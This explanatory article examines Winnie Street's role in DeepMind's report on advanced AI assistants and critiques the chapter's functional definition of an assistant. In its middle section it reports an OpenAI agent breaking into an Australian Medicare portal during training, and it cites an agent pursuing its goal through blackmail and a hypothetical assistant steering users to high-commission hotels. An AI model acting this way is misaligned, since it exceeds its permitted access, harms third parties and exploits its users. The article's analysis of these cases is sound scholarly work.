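# Winnie Street and the definition of an AI assistant in Google DeepMind's "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

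## The report and Winnie Street's part in it

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a book-length report that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2024. It has 57 authors and 20 chapters, and is about software that takes a request in ordinary language, such as a request to book a holiday, and carries out the necessary steps for the user. Winnie Street, then at Google Research, is one of the 57. She and six others wrote the second chapter, which defines an AI assistant.

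A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, which lets it write text of its own. An artificial agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, with some freedom in how it does so. In Chapter 3 of the report, Lisa Anne Hendricks and Verena Rieser explain how developers turn a newly trained language model into an assistant by prompting it, training it further on human judgements of good and bad replies, and connecting it to tools such as a calculator or a search engine.

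### Aims, method and limits

The chapters fall into six parts. Chapter 1 is the introduction. Chapters 2 to 4 are about the technology: what an assistant is, how engineers build one, and which types might appear. Chapters 5 to 8 cover value alignment (whether an assistant acts on the right values, and whose values those are), user well-being, safety and malicious use. Chapters 9 to 13 are about the individual user, and cover influence, anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to things that are not human), appropriate relationships, trust and privacy. Chapters 14 to 19 are about society, including cooperation between assistants, jobs, misinformation and energy use, and end with a chapter on evaluation. Chapter 20 brings together the opportunities, risks and recommendations.

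The report is intended to inform the everyday ethics and safety work of people who build and test assistants, and to guide policy discussion about safeguards and acceptable uses. It is also intended to support academic research and public discussion about which technologies people want. In Google DeepMind's announcement of 19 April 2024, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) called the work "one of our largest ethics foresight projects to date" and the "first systematic treatment" of its subject. Iason Gabriel and Arianna Manzini are the report's first two listed authors, so "first systematic treatment" is their assessment of their own work.

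Chapter 1 lists 16 groups of questions that guide the rest of the report. The first group is about what an advanced AI assistant is and how it differs from other AI technology, and Chapter 2 answers those questions.

The authors call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". In 2024 large companies were already putting assistants into products with billions of users, but there were few studies of how people live with a machine that can hold a fluent conversation about almost anything. By the time the harms are certain, they argue, the technology will be everywhere and hard to change, a worry they trace to David Collingridge's work in 1980. They conclude that ethicists have to start early, which means speculating about systems that in many cases do not exist yet. They try to base this speculation on the best available evidence about current trends, drawn from fields including psychology,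 economics and ecology.

"Sociotechnical" means that they study the technology together with the people who use it and the social system around both. Gabriel and Manzini give the example of thousands of assistants trying to book the same service for their users at the same moment and crashing the booking system. Each assistant does what its user wants, so a tester who examined only one assistant or one conversation would find nothing wrong.

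Groups of ethicists, scientists, engineers, designers and other specialists carried out overlapping investigations, and outside experts commented on the drafts. The report is mostly argument and synthesis, and its evidence comes largely from earlier studies. The authors name experiments as one way others could test their conjectures.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" acknowledges that its list of risks is probably incomplete. It accepts that some risks will become visible only once people use the technology, so it calls for continued monitoring. It also concedes that a text written mainly by subject specialists is likely to have blind spots. To address this, it suggests participatory research, in which the people whom a technology affects take part in the work.

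Their list of limits omits that Google builds assistants itself. Chapter 3 gives Google's Gemini models as an example of what developers can build assistants on. This doesn't make any of the arguments wrong, but it gives readers some reason to look closely at how Google's researchers define a product the company sells, and at what the definition includes and excludes.

### The wording of the definition

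A method of this kind depends heavily on definitions. Someone who writes about the risks of a future class of systems has to describe the class, because there is no existing product to point to. If the description is loose, two chapters can discuss different things under one name.

Street and six co-authors define an AI assistant as "an artificial agent with a natural language interface" whose function is "to plan and execute sequences of actions on the user's behalf", in one or more domains and "in line with the user's expectations". They describe the definition as a piece of conceptual engineering, meaning that they designed it to serve a purpose rather than to record how people already use the word. They also call it functional, because it defines an assistant by what the system is meant to do, and non-moralised, because a system need not be morally good to count as an assistant.

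The report's abstract has almost the same sentence, except that it defines "advanced AI assistants" rather than an "AI assistant", the term in Chapter 2. The wording doesn't distinguish an advanced assistant from an ordinary one. The closest Chapter 2 comes to a distinction is a remark that only systems based on large language models are likely to have the command of language that the authors expect of advanced assistants.

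The announcement words the definition even more loosely. In it, Gabriel and Manzini write of actions in line with a person's "aims", while the definition in Chapter 2 uses "expectations". An assistant that cancels a user's hotel and books a cheaper one across town may serve the user's aim of saving money but still do something the user never expected. That assistant has not fulfilled its function as Chapter 2 defines it. The announcement is a summary for the general public, so the difference probably reflects simplification more than disagreement, but the report is the better source for quoting the definition.

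Chapter 1 suggests several routes through the text, including a 10-minute and a 45-minute version and separate lists for people interested in technical safety, human–computer interaction or public policy. Chapter 2, which sets out the definition in full, is on only one of these lists, the one for readers interested in philosophical foundations. Most other readers will know the definition from the one-sentence version in the abstract or chapter outline, without the clarifications that Street and the other six attached to each phrase.

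### Where Street's name appears

The front page lists Street 22nd of the 57 authors, with the affiliation Google Research. Most of the available evidence about Street's part in the report comes from the chapter bylines, and Street appears in one of them, for Chapter 2.

Other people wrote the chapters on how users come to see a machine as human-like, grow attached to it or trust it. This may surprise readers who know Street's research, some of which concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel.

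| Chapter | Subject | Byline (surnames, in printed order) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Definitions | Keeling, Gabriel, Weidinger, Rieser, Lange, Street, Manzini |
| 10 | Anthropomorphism | Akbulut, Rieser, Weidinger, Manzini, Gabriel |
| 11 | Appropriate relationships | Manzini, Gabriel, Morris, Alberts, Keeling, Vallor |
| 12 | Trust | Manzini, Keeling, Marchal, Gabriel |

All of Street's six co-authors on Chapter 2 except Benjamin Lange are also credited on at least one of these three later chapters. Street may well have talked with colleagues about anthropomorphism or read their drafts, but there is no record of it. A citation that credits Street with the report's warnings about emotional dependence on chatbots would be a mistake.

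Street did not write Chapter 18, on environmental impact, or the conclusion. Chapter 18 is by Juan Mateos-Garcia, Sims Witherspoon and Gabriel, and the conclusion is by Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling. In the acknowledgements the authors thank 38 people for feedback and contributions. Street, being an author, is not among them. The acknowledgements do not explain how the authors divided the work.

A byline is decent evidence that a person contributed to a text and stands behind it, but it does not show who proposed the definition, who drafted which passage, or who persuaded the others to drop a weaker version. Street may have written whole pages of Chapter 2 or only commented on a nearly finished draft, and the byline would look the same.

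The names in this report are ordered too inconsistently to rank people by contribution. In many sciences the first author did most of the work and the last one supervised it, but here Lange comes before Street in the byline of Chapter 2 and directly after Street on the front page, while Manzini is second on the front page and last in the chapter. Part of the front page seems to follow the sequence of the chapters. Hendricks and Rieser, who wrote Chapter 3, are fourth and fifth, Canfer Akbulut, the first author of Chapter 10, is 13th, and Mateos-Garcia, the first author of Chapter 18, is 20th. Street comes just after that run, in 22nd place. If this reading is right, Street's place mainly reflects not having led a chapter, and it doesn't show that Street did less than the person in 15th place or more than the person in 40th.

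The evidence about Keeling is somewhat better. On the personal website *Geoff Keeling*, Keeling reports having led the project with Gabriel and Manzini. Keeling is also listed first in Chapter 2's byline, which is not alphabetical, and the chapter cites an earlier paper by Keeling and a co-author to support defining assistants by their function. Together, these facts make it likely that Keeling contributed most to the chapter, but they don't settle who contributed second most. The chapter cites no work by Street, but that means little, since the dated papers on Street's publication list are from 2025, the year after the report.

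Street is now a Senior Research Scientist on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team and a Fellow of the Institute of Philosophy at the University of London, according to PhilEvents' *Book Launch*, a notice for a May 2026 event. Street's research combines philosophy with empirical work on AI cognition, consciousness and moral status. Before that, Street worked as a software developer and studied privacy and trust in ambient computing, or computing built into a person's surroundings.

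That earlier work is close to the report's subject, because an assistant that manages someone's calendar and correspondence raises the same questions about what a machine should know and when a user should rely on it. This background may have influenced the last clause of the definition, which concerns user expectations, but this is only a guess, and others in the group had relevant experience too. Rieser, for example, had worked on spoken dialogue systems (the forerunners of today's assistants), including one that booked restaurants.

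Street does not appear to have published an account of the work on Chapter 2. Neither the biography in the PhilEvents notice nor the one NYU printed for Street and Keeling's August 2025 talk mentions the report. Street's official Google Research staff page lists three papers, but not the report. Keeling mentions Street only as the co-author of a later book on the welfare of AI systems. These omissions are not evidence against the byline, since researchers often leave a large joint report out of a short biography, particularly when their interests have since changed, as Street's seem to have done.

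## Why the chapter defines assistants by their purpose

Keeling, Street and their five co-authors explain in Chapter 2 why their definition is engineered, functional and non-moralised before they state it. They give reasons for each choice but spend little time on possible objections. No critic appears to have published an objection to these choices, so most objections have to come from analysis of the chapter's argument, with some help from later papers on related questions.

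### Designing a definition

Conceptual analysis starts from the question of what an AI assistant is. A philosopher taking this approach studies how people use the term and tries to state necessary and sufficient conditions, which all assistants and nothing else would meet. At a minimum, the conditions should fit most assistants and exclude most other things. The approach assumes that the question has a right answer and that ordinary usage is evidence for it.

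Conceptual engineering means deciding what a concept, here "assistant", *should* mean, given some practical aim. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines assistants this way to mark out a class of systems that raise similar ethical and social questions, so that people can discuss them together. The definition doesn't try to report how people use the word, so it can't be wrong about usage, but it may still fail to serve that purpose.

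The chapter illustrates the contrast with the loose everyday idea of chance and the exact mathematical idea of a probability measure. A probability measure gives each event a number between 0 and 1. When events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list of events is infinite. With a fair die, a two and a five each have probability 1/6, so the probability of getting either is 1/3. Statisticians use this rule because it suits their work, whether or not it matches what people mean by "chance".

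The chapter's statement of the rule omits the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Without it, a function that gives every event a probability of zero would qualify. This small omission doesn't harm the argument. If anything, it helps, because readers can find and fix a fault in an exact definition much more easily than in a vague one.

The authors start from the premise that a new term few people have thought about carefully may not pick out a stable concept, in which case conceptual analysis has nothing to find. They add that a designed definition limits the discussion to a clear class and avoids disputes over whether each example is really an assistant.

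Later work supports the first premise, at least for the related word "agent". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that people in AI use "agent" for everything from systems that answer a single prompt to systems that handle customer support over many steps. According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), researchers increasingly prefer "agentic" because "agent" is so ambiguous. This ambiguity is also a problem for the chapter, because its definition includes the phrase "artificial agent". The chapter stipulates a meaning for that phrase too, but any series of definitions must leave some terms undefined. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats an older complaint that many definitions of agency depend on further undefined terms, such as "perception", "action" and "goal".

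If the premise is true, it counts against conceptual analysis, but it doesn't settle which definition to design. Whoever designs the definition also influences which systems come under scrutiny, and most of the people who designed this one worked for Google, which sells assistants.

The closest published support for this worry is *Mind The Gap* (2026), which criticises regulators' definitions of agentic AI. One of its examples is a warning by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, that such systems might decide on new uses for personal data by themselves. *Mind The Gap* argues that if regulators define agentic AI as something that "reasons" and "decides", they will examine the system's supposed judgements and neglect the code and access permissions that control what it can do. The paper accuses regulators of misunderstanding the technology and does not accuse companies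 of protecting their products, but it shows how a definition can direct scrutiny to the wrong place.

The chapter's definition seems unlikely to protect Google in this way, because it covers the kind of product that Google sells. It leaves out systems that don't converse, such as the software that recommends videos on Google's YouTube, but there is an ordinary reason for that, since the report is about assistants.

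The chapter's definition also does not determine what the law covers. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act does not define "agent". Legislators defined "AI system" broadly so that they would not have to revise the law whenever designs changed, and AI agents fall within that definition. A company could not escape the Act by showing that its product is not an assistant in the chapter's sense.

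Conceptual analysis wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either, since somebody would still have to decide whose usage counts.

### Function and capability

A capability-based definition describes what a system can do, as in the chapter's example, "a system that can perform administrative tasks on behalf of its user". In the functional version, an assistant is a system that *ought* to perform those tasks. The word is used as in "a kettle ought to boil water", not in a moral sense. A system's function is roughly what its designers intend it to do.

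The chapter's first argument for defining AI assistants by their purpose is that people already define human assistants by their role. A sales assistant is someone whose job includes recommending products to customers, even if they are bad at it. A dentist who is good at recommending products is not a sales assistant. If AI assistants also have roles, people can draw on their existing understanding of what assistants are supposed to do.

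The chapter relies here on the ordinary usage of "assistant", just after declining to analyse ordinary usage. This is consistent, because a designer can keep whatever is useful in an old concept. But the argument then depends on how closely a software product resembles a person with a job, and the two differ in an important way. A sales assistant's duties come from a contract that employer and employee can both read, whereas a software system's function, as the chapter describes it, comes from its developers' intentions, which outsiders may not know.

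The other main argument for a functional definition is that it still counts a malfunctioning assistant as an assistant. A footnote considers the alternative of defining an AI assistant as any system that performs tasks for its user in line with the user's expectations. In the footnote's example, a system sends an email for its user, but not in the way the user expected. Perhaps the user wanted to tell a landlord that the rent would be two days late, and the system gave notice on the flat. The alternative definition would exclude this system because it did not meet the user's expectations. A functional definition includes it because its purpose is still to perform tasks as the user expects.

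The example is weaker than it looks, because the definition that fails in it is about what the system *does*, whereas a capability-based definition is about what the system *can* do. A system that handles a thousand emails properly and botches one still has the ability to handle emails, so a capability-based definition would still count it as an assistant.

The argument works better for a system that never had the ability. If a company released an email assistant that got nearly every message wrong, a capability-based definition would exclude it from any discussion of how assistants affect people, while a functional definition would include it as a defective assistant. Safety researchers and consumer bodies need to be able to discuss such products, so the chapter's conclusion holds, though on a narrower basis than its example suggests.

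"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also distinguishes malfunction from what it calls functioning improperly, where a system achieves its intended function in a way its designers did not intend. A definition that lists only abilities cannot capture this distinction because it leaves out what the designers intended.

The reliance on intention is also the weakest part of the functional approach. Intentions can be secret, or they can be mixed, as when one team builds a shopping assistant to help customers while another adjusts it to sell whatever earns the highest margin. They may also be missing. Someone can download an open model, which its developer has published for anyone to use and modify, and connect it to a calendar and an inbox, though the developer may never have meant it to be an assistant.

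This last case is fairly easy to resolve by treating whoever assembled the system as its designer. Mixed and secret intentions are harder to handle. EU lawmakers largely avoided the problem because their definition of an AI system, quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, covers systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove what a developer privately intended.

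*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* avoids it more completely, using "functional" in a different sense. It adopts an informal definition of agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. If a restaurant's web form stopped producing bookings, for example, an agent would learn this and find another way to book instead of continuing to fill in the form. An outsider could check this by experiment, without asking the developer. But the test shows only whether a system is an agent, not what it is supposed to do, and without knowing that, nobody can call it faulty.

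A better repair would build on the chapter's comparison with human jobs. A shop manager who secretly hopes that a new sales assistant will spy on colleagues doesn't change what a sales assistant is. Similarly, an AI system's function could depend on what its developer publicly offers it as, in advertising, documentation and terms of service. A system could then still malfunction, and outsiders would have evidence of its function that they could check. The chapter leaves some room for this reading, since it ties function to intentions only "in an appropriate way", but its rough explanation of function still refers to what designers intend.

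### Leaving moral requirements out

Under a moralised definition, something has to meet a moral standard to count as an assistant. In one of the chapter's examples, an assistant's function is to promote the user's well-being. In another, it is to strengthen the user's autonomy by helping the user make better choices. The authors choose a non-moralised definition, though conceptual engineering also allows definitions with moral criteria.

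"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" argues that a moralised definition would require a well-developed view of how developers should build and release assistants, and research on that question had only begun. Reasonable people also disagree about which goals an assistant may pursue, and a neutral definition lets them discuss the same thing despite that disagreement. For example, people who disagree about whether an assistant should refuse to help a user gamble can still agree that the system is an assistant.

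The drawback of defining assistants by their purpose is that a manipulative product can still be an assistant, and the word makes it sound helpful. But this also allows people to criticise the product as a *bad* assistant. If being good for the user were part of the definition, "harmful assistant" would be a contradiction. A company accused of manipulating its customers could then answer that its product was never an assistant, so standards for assistants did not apply.

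This reply works when developers meant a product to serve the user but it manipulates people because of poor design or careless training. It works less well when the developers intended the manipulation. If their intentions determine the product's function, then its function is to exploit the user, and may not be to act on the user's behalf. The most exploitative products would then fall outside the definition, even though the definition is morally neutral. Defining function by what a company publicly offers solves this problem too, because a company that sells a product as an assistant has to accept that others will judge it as one.

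### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Then, on 19 June, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

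OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month, there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

The agent was an assistant under a capability-based definition if it could plan and carry out research for someone, and the break-in doesn't change that. The break-in may even have revealed an ability that nobody had expected. But this definition provides no way to describe the break-in as a failure. The stricter definition from the email example requires an assistant to act as its user expects, so the agent would stop being an assistant when it broke in, which is when a safety researcher would most want to study it as one.

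Under a functional definition, the agent was an assistant that went wrong, provided that OpenAI meant it to work on someone's behalf. If its function was only to find out about medical spending, it functioned improperly, because it pursued its purpose in a way its designers did not intend. If its function also included staying within the user's expectations, as in the chapter's definition, the break-in was a malfunction however useful the data were. The second description is better because under it the break-in itself is the failure.

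The chapter's two examples of moralised definitions handle this case surprisingly badly, because both are about what is good for the user, and the injured party, the Australian government, was not the user. An agent that broke into a third party's system to get its user a better answer might still meet a requirement to promote the user's well-being.

*Mind The Gap*, which came out three months before the breach, offers another explanation. It argues that the instructions, permissions and software around an agent strictly limit its behaviour, and that an agent can put data to unplanned uses only if its developer failed to build adequate access controls. The breach fits the claim about access controls better than the claim about strict limits, because OpenAI's controls evidently did not keep the agent to its task. An investigator should look at those controls, but to call them inadequate, the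 investigator needs some idea of what the agent was supposed to do, which a functional definition provides.

The functional verdict depends on evidence of intention, and most of that evidence comes from OpenAI. The company said that "our models took actions we did not intend" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also said that nobody had asked the agent to break in. But the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed its officials, so his remark is not fully independent confirmation. OpenAI also had a reason to stress that the breach was unintended, because an inquiry was going to consider whether the company could face criminal charges. Its statement is plausible, since it is hard to see what it would gain from such a breach, but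 a definition based on developers' intentions will often depend on what developers say they intended.

It is also unclear whether the agent had a user. Coker reports that OpenAI's research team was using it to study public spending on medicines, which suggests that someone wanted the answer. However, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the unauthorised access "during internal training and evaluation", and Information Age reports that a review of billions of such runs brought the incident to light. In a training run, the task may be only an exercise, with nobody waiting for the result. The agent would then have no user to act for and no user expectations to violate. It seems reasonable to extend the chapter's definition by saying that a system in training already has the function of the product it is meant to become, much as a trainee nurse can fail at nursing before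 qualifying, but the chapter doesn't do this.

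## The five parts of the definition, tested on examples

Chapter 2 explains its definition of an AI assistant one phrase at a time: artificial agent, natural language interface, action on the user's behalf, one or more domains, and the user's expectations. The phrase about the user's expectations raises the most problems, and "one or more domains" excludes almost nothing.

### An artificial agent

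The main example of an artificial agent from Street and the other six authors is an AI assistant that a user asks to book a restaurant table for the evening. The assistant needs more information, so it asks about cuisine, location and time, and it may check the user's calendar for clashes. It searches the web for suitable places, asks the user about them, then fills in and submits the form on a restaurant's website.

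The user asked only for a table, and the assistant worked out the rest. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" contrasts this with translation programs, calculators and compilers (programs that turn code into instructions a computer can run), which perform tasks in a predetermined way. The contrast is clear for calculators but less clear for translation programs, which can run on the same kind of language model as an assistant. Nobody decides in advance how such a program will translate a pun. A better test is whether the system chooses what to do next. The booking assistant has to choose between asking another question, searching further and booking, while the translation program translates whatever it receives.

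"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also distinguishes an assistant from a part of the user's mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. Its entries guide his life much as beliefs guide other people's, so Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind. According to Chapter 2, an AI assistant can serve as someone's memory, but it isn't *merely* an external part of the user's mind. Unlike Otto's notebook, an assistant is a unified agent that can act against the expectations of its user, its developer or society, for example by booking the wrong restaurant.

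This allows an assistant to be both. If Otto had an assistant instead of a notebook, its record of his address might be part of his mind, while its decision to order him a taxi would be the act of a separate agent. Keeling and Street return to Otto in their short book *Emerging Questions in AI Welfare* (dated June 2026 in the bookseller Schweitzer Online's listing). They write that AI systems could easily replace the notebook, and that people who relied on an agent's chat history might develop a personal stake in its survival. If so, a company that wiped the history in a software update might be directly harming the user.

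### Mental states and moral standing

People who call a human being an agent usually mean that the person acts on beliefs and desires. In Chapter 2, "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" does not claim that AI assistants have either. It does allow that attributing beliefs and desires to an assistant may help people predict what it will do, and adds that this may be all there is to human agency too. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it.

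Street also wrote about this idea alone in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024), a workshop paper from the month after the report. Citing Dennett, Street argued that seeing human-like mental states in a language model can be useful if it helps users predict the model, and harmful if it gives them false expectations. In July 2024, Keeling and Street published *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, which examined what researchers mean when they say that a model is 95% confident of something. One way to measure this is to ask the model the same question 100 times and count how often it gives the same answer. Keeling and Street concluded that researchers mean such statements literally and that models could plausibly have degrees of confidence. But they found the evidence inconclusive, and thought the usual measurements might be wrong even if models do have degrees of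 confidence.

A later paper, *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), goes further than the chapter. It argues that people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots gives some reason to accept those attributions, unless there is evidence against them. It is more cautious about consciousness. It also warns against reading too much into a model's mistakes. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may receive the word as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", so its error may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

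*AI and World Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that attributing mental states to language models is wrong. It argues that people instinctively see a mind in anything that can converse, and that models produce phrases like "I feel" because of their training data. Grzankowski and colleagues had already considered arguments of this type, and they deny that explaining where a behaviour came from settles whether there is a mind behind it. This is a good reply to a flat denial, but it isn't direct evidence that any model has a belief. The definition doesn't depend on who is right, because the booking assistant is an agent in the chapter's sense either way.

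A further question is whether an assistant has moral standing, which means that it matters for its own sake and people can wrong it. In a footnote to Chapter 5, Gabriel and Keeling assume that the assistants in the report don't have moral standing, so their account of alignment gives no moral weight to an assistant's own goals. Bradley and Saad (2025), by contrast, hold in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI development should avoid mistreating any AI systems that merit moral consideration, as well as avoiding systems that threaten humanity.

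In later work, Street treats the question as open. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues had language models play a simple game for points and told them the highest-scoring option would cause them pain. Some models gave up points, and did so more as the threatened pain became more intense. The result suggests these models represent how pain motivates people, but it doesn't show that they feel pain, since their training data contain many human descriptions of it.

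In the 2026 book, Keeling and Street say they have close to zero confidence that AI systems have welfare, which fits the footnote's assumption, but they still think the question deserves research. Gabriel and Keeling have also become less categorical. In their 2025 article "A matter of principle?", they leave open the possibility that AI systems will one day have claims of their own.

### A natural language interface

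The second part of the definition requires two-way conversation. An AI assistant receives instructions in ordinary language, replies to them and asks for clarification, whether in text, speech or Braille. This excludes the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, which assists people but has a restricted set of inputs and outputs.

The authors argue that two-way conversation makes assistants an inherently social technology because it depends on mutual understanding. If a user requests "somewhere nice, but not too loud", an assistant can ask whether "nice" means expensive, which a booking form can't do. Conversation also lets people without specialist knowledge use the technology, though the authors note that this depends on which languages the assistant handles well.

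People can converse with an assistant without understanding it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what AI agents could do and what their own role was. Some hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how much the agent might do, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". Unlike a form with four boxes, an empty chat window doesn't show users what it accepts.

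### Acting for a user, in one or more domains

In the chapter, acting on a user's behalf means having bounded autonomy. The assistant can plan and act by itself, but only within the scope of the user's goals, and it should not set and pursue goals of its own. The booking assistant may check the calendar, because that serves the user's goal of having dinner out, but it should not decide that the user needs to lose weight and therefore book only salad bars. A system that did this would be malfunctioning, but it would still be an assistant.

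Bounded autonomy limits an assistant's goals much more than its methods. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses an agent that identified its goal correctly but pursued it through coercion and blackmail, which no reasonable user would have intended. Similarly, an assistant that threatened a restaurant with bad reviews to get a table would be working towards its user's goal. This would count as a failure only because of the definition's final phrase, about expectations.

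An assistant can have more than one user. A personal assistant mainly serves one individual, a semi-personal one serves a small group such as a family, and an impersonal one serves anyone who meets some condition, such as any customer with a question about an order. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" focuses mainly on personal assistants, and its definition is harder to apply to the others. For example, if one parent asks a family's assistant to book a holiday during the other parent's exams, the assistant can't act in line with both parents' goals.

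In customer service, it can be hard to say who the user is. Suppose a customer wants a refund and the shop has told its assistant to offer vouchers. The customer receives the assistance, but the shop set the goal. Perhaps the shop is the user, or perhaps the system is the customer's assistant only when the two want the same thing. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" doesn't settle this, though it acknowledges that the relationship between users and agents may affect how much autonomy an assistant should have.

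The fourth phrase, "one or more domains", covers assistants ranging from specialists to generalists. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" compares a physician assistant who specialises in surgery with a chief executive's personal assistant, who has to deal with whatever comes up. It adds that even a narrow AI assistant has considerable autonomy within its field and may draw on general abilities such as understanding language. The phrase is a useful clarification but excludes little, since anything that performs tasks performs them in at least one domain.

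### What the user expects

The chapter's final requirement is that an AI assistant should act largely in line with the user's expectations, which constrain it in addition to the user's instructions. The assistant has to consider how likely the user thinks each strategy is, and avoid those the user thinks unlikely, because they would surprise the user. Before using such a strategy, it should check with the user.

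Suppose a user in London tells an assistant, "Get me to Edinburgh by noon on Friday." The user thinks the assistant will book a train with probability 0.70, a flight with probability 0.25 and an overnight coach with probability 0.05. A standard formula for surprise in information theory is log₂(1/*p*), measured in bits, where *p* is the probability of the event, so less probable events are more surprising. The chapter itself gives no formula for surprise.

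| Booking | User's probability | Surprise (bits) | User's actual opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.70 | 0.5 | Happy with it |
| Flight | 0.25 | 2.0 | Trying to give up flying |
| Overnight coach | 0.05 | 4.3 | Would love to save £80 |

The chapter also gives no threshold for "improbable". With a threshold of 0.10, the assistant could book the train or the flight immediately but would have to ask about the coach. With a threshold of 0.30, it would have to ask about the flight too. If the user agrees to the coach, its probability rises to nearly 1 and booking it is no longer surprising, so the assistant can be inventive without breaking the rule if it checks in first.

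The last column of the table shows the most obvious weakness of this approach, which is that improbable and unwelcome are different things. Checking in works well for the coach, which is improbable but welcome, and requires one question. The flight is unwelcome but not very improbable, so with a threshold of 0.10 the assistant books it without asking. A higher threshold would make the assistant ask about this flight, but not about an unwelcome booking that the user thought 90% likely.

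An assistant can also act in line with its users' expectations while treating them badly, if they have come to expect bad treatment. For example, a free travel assistant might always book whichever hotel pays it the highest commission. After a few trips, its users are 90% sure that it will do so again. If it does, it meets this part of the definition, and it has no reason to check in with them because nothing it does is surprising.

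"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" partly answers this objection by saying that an assistant should follow norms, and that these may change as users form informed preferences about what assistants "should and should not do". Here, expecting something means requiring it, as when a teacher expects homework on Monday from a pupil who has never handed it in. But the chapter's explanation of surprise uses "expect" only in the sense of predicting. A footnote adds that the interests of society and developers matter as well as users' expectations, so the chapter doesn't claim that an unsurprising assistant is a good one. The commission-seeking assistant may also fail the requirement to act on the user's behalf, but it still passes the test of expectations when it should fail.

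How surprising a booking is also depends on how specifically it is described. If 14 trains would arrive in time and the user thinks each equally likely, the probability of any particular train is 0.70/14, or 0.05, so booking the 9:30 is as surprising as booking the coach. Every booking is improbable if the description includes the seat number. Checking in with the user doesn't solve this, because there would always be another improbable detail to ask about.

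The natural solution is to group strategies by differences that matter to the user, such as whether they travel by train or coach, which most people care about, rather than whether they sit in seat 31 or 32, which few do. But the assistant then needs to know what the user cares about as well as what the user predicts. It could then also check in before doing anything the user would probably object to, even if the user could predict it, which would deal with the flight and the hotel commissions. This amendment keeps the definition non-moralised because it refers to what users want, not to what is good for them.

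With or without the amendment, the assistant has to estimate the user's probabilities because it can't see them. That takes theory of mind, which Street was studying when the report came out. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) gave five language models a handwritten test of nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes about a third. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached adult level overall and beat adults on questions with six levels of nesting. Street and colleagues inferred in the preprint that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity" for theory of mind. The 2025 journal version says only that large models' linguistic abilities may support more complex inferences of this kind, according to the abstract on Google Research's page.

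Other results from that period are mixed. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of tasks about other people's false beliefs, about as well as six-year-old children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports some scores above human level and others about 10 percentage points below it, as well as errors on modified versions of the tasks. Spelling out what the modified scene implied removed many of those errors. These studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about what assistants can do in late 2026.

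A more lasting difficulty is that a short message may not contain enough information for even the best reader to work out what the user means. Street's workshop paper notes that people misunderstand each other even when they have facial expressions and tone of voice to help. In one of its examples, a user complains about their boss and the model sends a resignation email, when the user only wanted clarification about a new project. Checking in would prevent this only if the model treated its interpretation as uncertain, since otherwise it would have no reason to ask.

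Experience with real agents supports this concern. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, suggests importance as another trigger for checking in. To be included, a system has to perform most tasks independently, but it may still rely on a person for "critical determinations". Importance is often easier to judge than surprise, because an assistant can know that a resignation is a serious step without working out what its user is thinking.

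### Newer definitions, longer tasks and teams

OpenAI's current definition of agents, which Lassiter and Bent quote, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It is close to the chapter's definition but has no requirement about expectations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, depart further from the chapter's definition, although Gabriel also co-wrote Chapter 2. They define AI agents by the ability to take complex, goal-directed action across multiple domains with limited external control. Their definition mentions neither a user nor a conversation, so it can cover Waymo's self-driving cars, which Chapter 2 leaves out. It suits their purpose of comparing agents of all kinds, but it gives no standard for saying that an agent has let its user down.

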